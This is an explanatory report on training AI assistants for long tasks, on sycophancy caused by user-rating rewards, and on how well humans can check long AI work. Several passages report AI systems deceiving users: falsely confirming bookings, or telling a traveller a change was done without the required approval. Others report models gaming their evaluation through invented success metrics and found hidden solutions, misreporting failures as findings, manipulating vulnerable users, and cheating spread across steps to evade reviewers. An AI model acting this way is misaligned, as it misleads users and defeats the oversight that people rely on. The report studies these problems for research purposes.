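METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The chains of problems can't be divided this way, because each answer feeds into the next. But the order of work is fixed, and nothing the model finds along the way should make it change the plan. METR's typical multi-hour task, by contrast, is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

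### What short examples leave out

An assistant trained only on short examples may be able to use every command a long task requires but still be unable to organise the work. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, argue that short examples don't fully show how to gather evidence, change a plan, or go back to earlier work when a later check fails. They built TerminalHorizon, a system that automatically generates long command-line tasks.

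A difficult task can become too easy if its set-up already does part of the work. For example, if the assistant is meant to write a function that the supplied files already contain, it may only have to change one number. TerminalHorizon therefore has a separate agent attempt each task without seeing the solution. TerminalHorizon then looks for work that the set-up had already done and rebuilds the task so that the agent has to do it. A second stage adds requirements that depend on the agent's earlier results.

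The researchers recorded a stronger model doing these tasks and trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate 2,852 of the recordings. The recordings averaged 52.8 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for tasks from nine other collections. The model's success rate on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 test rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. Another model built from Qwen3.5-27B reached 52.8% after training on more than ten times as many recordings.

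One example shows the behaviour the developers wanted. The models had 12 hours to combine several views of a scene into one three-dimensional reconstruction. The original model invented a measure of success, scored well on it, and stopped after 12 minutes. The measure compared the result with only one view, so it couldn't detect surfaces visible only from other views. The trained model left out one view at a time to check the others, found gaps in its coverage, and improved its method. Its final score on a hidden test was 27% higher.

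The main results don't isolate the effect of task length, because TerminalHorizon's tasks also differ in subject and design from the tasks they were compared with. The trained model also got slightly better at ordinary mathematics problems, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied how much of each long recording a model imitated. A model trained on the first 12,000 tokens solved 29 tasks on Terminal-Bench, compared with 26 for one trained on the first 16,000. Models trained on short openings tended to stop too early, and those trained on very long ones to carry on for too long. Models trained on intermediate lengths learned to recover from errors.

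Dang and colleagues got the best results by training first on short openings, then on only the continuations to which the resulting model assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised from 9 to 14 the number of tasks that the model solved in at least six of eight attempts. Models apparently learn something from long examples that they don't learn from short ones, but they may need to learn the short part first.

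### Rewarding runs that take hours

Both of those studies used imitation, where the trainer doesn't have to wait for a result. Reinforcement learning can be slow because the model has to complete its own attempts. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba uses reinforcement learning to train assistants that build whole software projects from a written description.

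Alibaba compares 16 attempts at each task, much as GRPO does, so it can't calculate any attempt's advantage until the slowest one has finished. With a 122-billion-parameter model, attempts took 1.93 hours on average, and the slowest of the 16 averaged nearly three hours. With a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, the slowest attempt took at least four hours on 61% of the tasks with complete timings.

Expensive processors can sit idle during these waits. QwenGyre switches them from running attempts to training the model as attempts finish, then switches them back. It completed 48 updates of the larger model in 75 hours, while two setups that were more conventional took 91 and 135 hours.

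A multi-hour attempt also produces several transcripts, because the assistant summarises its history when its memory fills up and hands some jobs to helper agents with separate memories. The trainer picks at most five of these transcripts and gives them all the same advantage. Hundreds of interactions therefore share one score, as in the simplest version of the migration.

That score can at least reflect partial success. When an attempt runs out of time, Alibaba scores its partial work where possible, because giving every unfinished attempt a zero would hide which ones got further. This avoids the all-or-nothing scoring that Ren and Xie showed can be exponentially hard to learn from.

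Over the 48 updates, the larger model's score on a test of building software projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Each update used 32 tasks with 16 attempts per task, for a total of about 24,600 attempts. At about 700,000 tokens per attempt, that is roughly 17 billion tokens.

This takes a lot of compute, but far less than learning everything through multi-hour attempts would. The model already scored 52.5% before this training. Cotra's effective horizon was an average over training, so a developer can keep it low by teaching most skills with quick feedback and saving the long episodes for the end.

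Wang and colleagues compared ways of scheduling processors and used the same kind of training task for all of them, so their experiment doesn't show that the long episodes were necessary. A model trained for the same 75 hours on short coding tasks might have improved as much.

### Rewarding only the final state

Microsoft's ThinkingBox gives a simpler example of outcome feedback. It simulates office work such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The assistant gets no reward until the end of a task, when a program checks the company's records (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*). The reward is 1 if every required change has been made and nothing else has changed, and 0 otherwise. A few tasks also include a check of the final message to the customer.

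This catches failures that a transcript may not show. In an example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller that everything was done. After 50 reinforcement learning updates on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

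Over the full set of 507 tasks, the average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. But the number it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026). Training made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, but did not extend the range of tasks it could do.

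The choice of training tasks may help explain this. Microsoft used 187 tasks on which the original model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This makes sense with GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of identical scores, but it left the hardest tasks out of training.

ThinkingBox's tasks are also short, averaging 4.4 to 8.8 actions depending on the type of business, so its results don't show that a final check is enough for work lasting hours. Microsoft points out that checking the final state works only if the tester controls the starting point and every way the records can change. Few live company systems meet that condition.

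### Working without a reset

In most training, each task begins in a fresh session, but a deployed assistant often keeps its files and conversation from one task to the next. In *No Reset*, a study from Meta, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested assistants this way on up to 40 ordinary tasks in a row. This exposes a skill that isolated tasks don't, though it isn't one long task by METR's definition.

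The strong models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept nearly the same average success rate as when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's rate fell by 5.9 percentage points. All three did less work per task, writing 20–60% fewer tokens. They also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on a set of software tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

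The assistants reused their earlier work, including its mistakes. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, so the assistant used it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across the three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had fetched everything. (The comparison is only observational, since the tasks may have differed too.)

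When Froger and colleagues let the three models keep up to 900,000 tokens of history on the software tasks, all three did worse than with a shorter history and regular summaries.

They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on simulated office and phone tasks in several ways, and tested it on software tasks that it hadn't trained on:

| Further training | Success with a fresh start for each task | Success in one continuous session |
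|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| One task, fresh start | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Six tasks in a row, fresh start | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| One task, after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Ordinary training on isolated tasks didn't help in a continuous session, and on one set of phone tasks it may have hurt. On those tasks, the model's success rate rose from 86.1% to 88.6% when each task started fresh, but fell from 84.4% to 82.1% in a continuous session. Both changes are within the margin of error.

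The "long history" was a recording, about 100,000 tokens long, of the original model attempting earlier tasks and failing about three quarters of them. The trainer kept this recording fixed and trained the model only on what it did next. Adding the history to single-task training recovered nearly all the lost performance, even though the reward still depended on one task.

In the six-task version, the reward for each task except the last was

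0.85 × (its own score) + 0.15 × (average score of the later tasks).

The second term encourages the model to leave useful files behind, but removing it made only a small difference. Training on six tasks in a row improved efficiency more clearly. The resulting model wrote 21–41% fewer tokens than the model trained on single tasks that each followed a long history.

Assistants can also learn to cheat in continuous sessions. In a faulty pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, the original solutions were hidden in the software's history. Assistants found them during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third task. This never happened when each task started afresh, because the reset erased what the assistant had discovered. If the reward also included scores on later tasks, it would reinforce the search that found the solutions. MONA removes this kind of incentive.

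### What seems to need long training

An assistant can learn many of the skills needed for long work from quick feedback, including running commands and reading code. There is better evidence that long training helps with behaviour that matters only after a lot of work has been done, such as when the assistant tests its work after dozens of tasks, questions an old script, or decides whether to stop.

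Even there, a long history may matter more than a long delay before the reward. A trainer could prepare an assistant for step 33 of the migration by starting it from recordings of the first 32 steps, mistakes included, and scoring only what it does next. That would take much less computation than running every attempt from the beginning, and would give the assistant practice with a messy database. It wouldn't teach the assistant to keep the time zones at step 7 unless the judge of that step already knew about the billing run. Froger and colleagues' tasks were independent of one another, so their experiment provides little evidence about early decisions that determine whether a whole project succeeds.

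Outsiders know much less about how developers train the strongest models. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. METR based this partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, METR's separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research appeared with heavy redactions. Even the more open reports leave gaps, since Alibaba built its training tasks internally and Microsoft didn't release its 187 tasks.

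A published time horizon doesn't show how long a model's training episodes were, or how strongly later results affected the rewards for earlier actions. Hubinger's worry about outcome-based training applies mainly to systems that learned from rewards over long, real-world tasks. From the outside, such a system could look the same as one that learned to do short steps very reliably and then practised continuing from long histories.

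## Observations of assistants tuned to immediate reactions

Developers rarely explain how a particular reward changed a widely used product. OpenAI did so twice in spring 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. One of the rewards behind that update had a very short horizon, since it depended on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

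OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company trains each update with a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or their real interests. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

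Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be a useful signal, but giving them more weight can lead training to favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the same scores give the honest reply 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72.

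Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

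The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between replies. If people like flattery when they first read it, a flattering model gets more reward in training and also does well in the test.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

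In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and was revising its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction a heavy weight. In the second, on 2 May, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, and it committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI didn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction, which is difficult to do.

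The episode can't establish how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Training on thumbs alone

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied user feedback without those other changes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had language models play the users. In each round, the assistant learned from conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

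In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket, and its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users rated the assistant long before they would have reached the airport, and they tended to mark it down for mentioning the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users told the assistant about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Williams and colleagues had only 2% of these users reward the assistant for encouraging them to give in. The assistant learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else proper advice.

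A small minority of users is enough to train an assistant to give some people encouragement instead of good advice. If 2% of users reward encouragement and 98% reward good advice, an assistant that always gives good advice pleases 98% of them, while one that tells the groups apart and responds accordingly pleases everyone. Training favours the second assistant, and a company that looks only at average ratings will see a slightly better product.

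The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, which makes OpenAI's good results on its own standard tests less surprising.

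These experiments show what training on exploitable feedback can produce, but not how common such feedback is. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, which real users might do less readily.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

A developer could still have users judge the assistant, but ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. A chatbot that recommends one by falsely claiming it has 8K may get a good rating if the customer rates it before the television arrives.

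Liang and colleagues scored the real result separately from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customers for both. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while customers' average actual result fell below zero, meaning they would have done better on average to buy nothing. With later ratings, both satisfaction and actual results rose.

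They then tested two such chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the measure in the first row would have shown the two chatbots to be about equally good. The difference in the other rows is large, but the task favoured hindsight. The purchases were imaginary, each customer had one clear requirement, and buyers learned from the study whether the product met it.

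A user's immediate rating, like an overseer's approval of a step, is partly a guess about the future. The earlier bound of 2εH applies when the judge's scores are wrong by at most ε. With immediate ratings, the chatbot's own claims cause the error, so training favours the replies that users overrate most, and ε can grow as the chatbot improves.

### When later feedback rewards steering

Liang and colleagues' method prevents one kind of cheating by keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said. For example, a television has the same resolution however the chatbot describes it. But the chatbot still influences what the customer buys, and in more complicated situations an assistant can influence the outcome itself. Feedback from consequences can then bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, as it did in MONA's loan experiment when approval depended on a frozen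 model's later results.

In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then decided and reported back. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Its reward depended on the early, pleasant consequence of the user's decision but not on any later harm.

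Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but training was so unstable at that length that the result is weak evidence about better methods.

Later ratings are therefore most useful when the user can easily recognise the consequence and the assistant can't alter it, as with the resolution of a television. They are less useful when someone has left a partner on an assistant's advice, because that person can't see how the relationship would have gone and may ask the same assistant whether leaving was the right decision.

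### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A milder way to lengthen the horizon is to reward each reply for how the whole conversation goes. Single-reply training discourages clarifying questions, because a question leaves the user without an answer for the moment. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had a language model play the user and continue the conversation after each candidate reply. The reply's reward was the average, over these simulated continuations, of

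task success + engagement − a penalty for length.

One training reward estimates a reply's Q-value, meaning its expected long-term value, over a set number of further turns. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. The original model adds steps the user didn't ask for, such as deleting common words, and the code is still wrong after the user corrects it. The model trained on this reward first asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the original model's reply, but the reward was higher for the question because it led to correct code.

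Wu and colleagues also used the same reward without simulating future turns, which directly tests the effect of looking ahead. In document writing with simulated users, looking one to three turns ahead produced better documents and shorter conversations than scoring only the immediate reply.

They then asked 201 people to write documents with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Nobody used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the human results show that CollabLLM's training helped, but not that its longer horizon was the reason.

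The training also made CollabLLM less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate test, it did so for 72% of them, down from 90% for the original model, though it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%.

Training with a simulated user can also raise an assistant's scores without making people prefer it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small assistant and varied only the simulated user. Each conversation had up to five exchanges, and two language models gave it one score at the end. In the simplest version, an ordinary chatbot played the user. The assistant's scores rose in training, but when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the trained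 assistant 58% of the time when the simulated user had learned from real people's messages to chatbots.

Suh and colleagues blame the artificial users for being too cooperative and predictable. CollabLLM's users were also role-played, yet real people liked the result, perhaps because part of its reward compared the finished work with a known solution. On a benchmark built from real requests, the better simulator helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference to mathematics or coding. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) extends this work by varying both the source of the reward and who plays the user.

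"Long-term" in these studies means until the end of a conversation, which averaged 28 minutes in Wu and colleagues' experiment. That is long enough to reward a good clarifying question, but too short to show whether somebody has come to rely on an assistant's judgement.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of that reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave a person with false beliefs, replace the person's own moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read and classify the conversations.

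In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

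In a typical severe case, a user who suspected a conspiracy repeatedly asked Claude whether the evidence supported it, and Claude emphatically agreed. In other severe cases, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Users mostly asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to what they got.

To compare these risks with users' reactions, Sharma and colleagues classified a second sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held within every topic, so differences in how people rate topics such as relationship advice and computer code don't fully explain it.

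Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent messages it had written. Some wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave above-average ratings. Hindsight feedback therefore can't correct mistakes that users haven't noticed.

Developers often score replies with a reward model, also called a preference model, so replies that users rate highly don't necessarily earn high rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that the model scored highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores neither raised nor lowered the share of replies that took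 over much of the user's judgement. This preference model therefore didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but training an assistant to score well on it wouldn't remove the behaviour either.

The rates are rough estimates. The classifier was within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could often have confused mild cases with moderate ones. An earlier screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues looked at one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude.

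### What a control group would add

Google had a similar problem with search advertising. Extra adverts bring in money at once, but people who see bad ones may learn to ignore adverts altogether. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google measured this learning with randomly chosen groups. One group saw a changed selection of adverts for a while, and a control group saw the usual selection. Google then showed both groups the same adverts, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what people had learned earlier.

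People became more or less willing to click on adverts depending on the quality of those they had already seen. Researchers used these results to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, and Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. An ordinary test of immediate revenue would have favoured more adverts. An AI developer has a harder task than Google did, because nobody can count good decisions about a marriage the way Google could count clicks.

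Sharma and colleagues had no control group. Their data can show that worrying conversations occur, roughly how often, and that users who rate them tend to like them. This is enough to make thumbs-up a doubtful measure of users' interests. The data can't show whether Claude caused a false belief or agreed with one the user would have held anyway. They also can't show that the same user would have rated a more independent reply lower, since people who want to be told what to do may give higher ratings in general.

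Worrying conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, particularly from about June, soon after Anthropic released new models. This trend is hard to interpret because the increase was gradual, and different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a real conflict with someone else. These studies concern the effects of using an assistant or of how it replies. To learn how training on immediate ratings affects users, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical assistants, one with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one without, randomly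 assign users to them for some months, and compare how those users' decisions turned out.

Outside researchers can't easily run a controlled experiment because they don't choose which model each user gets. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude usage data through its privacy-preserving tool. This kind of access gives independent researchers better observations but still no control group.

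## Measurements: how well people can check long work

An engineer can check whether the database migration went well by running last month's billing, going through the 40 steps, or reading the reasoning the assistant wrote as it worked. For a job this size, she could do all three. Assistants now finish some software tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues report that such models' abilities are getting harder to measure. The difficulty of checking long work also affects training, because someone or something has to judge the work before it can earn a reward.

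### Judging the finished work

A program can test finished software in minutes, even if the software took days to write. But software that passes the tests doesn't always work. Chen and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for fixing software bugs. The research traced a substantial share of reported successes to weak tests or to answers that had leaked into the training data.

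A lot of long work has no automatic test, so a person has to judge it. In October 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

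Epoch scored the work against the requirements it would use for an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

A model can meet most of a task's requirements on average and still rarely produce work that is ready to use. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten in about 14% of attempts. If the chance is 65%, it meets all ten in about 1%.

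Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor on one kind of work, analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hand grading therefore revealed a large difference that did not appear in automatic tests.

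One mistake from the October round would have been hard to find in a finished report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusions might have found them surprising, but would have had to look at the failed runs and the token limit to find the error.

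Another test, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Scale AI, which helped to create the index, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare each AI version with one that a paid professional made. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's version to be at least as good in 15.8% of projects. The best AI system scored 2.5% when the index launched.

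These evaluators could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which an ordinary client wouldn't have, since a client who had one wouldn't need the AI's. Epoch's graders also do this kind of work themselves. Both tests therefore show what experts can find under good conditions. They don't show how well clients would judge work in a field they don't know, which is often why they ask for help.

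### More work than reviewers can read

Epoch's October round produced 66 pieces of work, few enough to grade by hand. A company whose programmers all use AI assistants has far more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

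The company came close to its target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. Their total number had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
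| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully before approving them. But the steady number of pull requests that received comments suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved most of the extra work without reading it closely.

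Reviewers didn't pay less attention to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was set, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They didn't need more rounds of revision, so extra repairs probably didn't cause the delay.

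The company's rough measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code than a new feature, whether the researchers looked 7 or 14 days ahead. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about slow damage, because two weeks is a short time. The missing time zones in the migration, for example, could easily go unnoticed until the end of the month.

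The study covered only one company, with enthusiastic managers and no limit on spending for AI tools, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign developers to use AI. It still shows how oversight can decline without anyone deciding that it should. The official target counted merged pull requests, so it reflected the extra output but not the change in who was checking it.

### The arithmetic of checking every step

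Suppose an assistant takes 200 steps to finish a task, and each step independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. The chance that the whole run is free of faults is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If a checker reviews every step and fixes 90% of the faults, the chance that a given step is still faulty falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a fault-free run rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. At three minutes per step, the review takes 10 hours.

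That is a large improvement, but the checking is slow. If an assistant needed 200 steps for a typical project in the Remote Labor Index, checking them would take 10 hours, while a professional would take 11.5 hours to do the project. The client would save little time, and 18% of projects would still be faulty.

Checking fewer steps saves time but gives up most of the benefit. If the checker looks at 20 random steps, she needs only an hour, but the share of clean runs rises from 13% to just 16%. If she checks 68% of the steps, the share of pull requests that got any human review in the software company, 46% of runs end clean. At 21%, the share that got a written comment, it is 20%. (A pull request is usually much larger than a step, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the benefit disappears.)

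She could instead concentrate on the steps that would be hardest to undo. If there are 20 of them, she can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours. This is sensible for obviously dangerous steps, such as deleting the old database, but it doesn't help with step 7 of the migration, where dropping the time zones looks like a routine formatting decision.

False alarms add to the work. A run of 200 steps contains two faults on average, and the checker catches 1.8 of them. If she wrongly flags 2% of the sound steps, she raises about four false alarms per run, so roughly two thirds of her alarms are false. Somebody has to investigate each alarm and may break a sound step while trying to fix it.

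The trainer can also use her marks as feedback on individual steps. If this lowered the assistant's fault rate from 1% to 0.1%, 82% of its later runs would be clean without any checking. Ten hours of checking might therefore be worthwhile during training even when it takes too long for everyday use.

### Faults that lie between steps

All these figures are based on the assumption that every fault belongs to one step. But two steps can each be reasonable and still not work together. For example, the assistant might export prices in cents at step 30, which the instructions allow, and then import them at step 150 into a program that reads prices as dollars. Both commands would work correctly, but every customer's bill would be a hundred times too high.

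A run of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs of steps. A checker who spent three minutes on each pair would need 995 hours, or about 25 working weeks. If one pair in 100,000 conflicts, only 82% of runs have no conflicts. A checker who examined each step separately and found every fault within it would therefore leave at most 82% of runs clean. If she missed 10% of those faults, 67% of runs would be clean.

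The problem also grows faster than the task. With 400 steps, 67% of runs have no faults within single steps that she misses. But there are 79,800 pairs of steps, and only 45% of runs have no conflicts between steps.

In practice, most pairs of steps are unrelated. If each step uses the results of about five earlier ones, the checker has around 1,000 connections to examine, which would take 50 hours. She also needs to know what the connections are. An end-to-end test such as the billing run doesn't require her to know them, so it would find the wrong prices as well as the missing time zones.

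Cheating spread over several steps is even harder to catch than random conflicts, because a system that has learned to cheat this way will tend to choose steps that look harmless one at a time. Random conflicts would occur at the same rate whether or not the checker could recognise them.

### Checkers who miss the same things

A second checker can catch some of the faults that the first misses, but faults that one person misses are often hard for others to see too. For example, none of the engineers may know that the billing system needs time zones. If the two checkers missed faults independently, together they would miss only 1% of them, and 98% of the 200-step runs would end with no missed faults.

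The table below gives the share of clean runs in three cases. In each, one checker by herself catches 90% of faults.

| Checkers | Hours of checking | Misses are independent | Half of her misses are invisible to everyone | All of her misses are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 30 | 99.8% | 90% | 82% |

If half of the first checker's misses are errors that no one would catch, a second checker helps but a third adds almost nothing. A useful second checker is someone whose knowledge differs from the first's, such as an accountant who has worked with the bills.

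Copies of one AI model are likely to be poor at checking each other's work. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. Research that Chen and colleagues cite also shows that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they get outside information to test it against. A model that can run the billing program is much more likely to find the missing time zones than one that only rereads its plan.

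Training an assistant on a checker's marks can increase the share of its faults that she misses. Suppose she sees 90% of the faults, and training removes nine tenths of those but none of the others, because only the faults she sees lower the reward. The assistant's fault rate falls from 1% to 0.19%, but more than half of the remaining faults are ones she can't see. Her catch rate therefore drops from 90% to 47%, although she is as skilled as before. Checked runs are still clean only 82% of the time.

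A developer who measured before training how often reviewers catch faults, and still relied on that figure afterward, would be far too confident. To update it, the developer would need another source of information about faults, such as actual results or a separate group of experts whose marks are never used in training.

### Early tests with books and research papers

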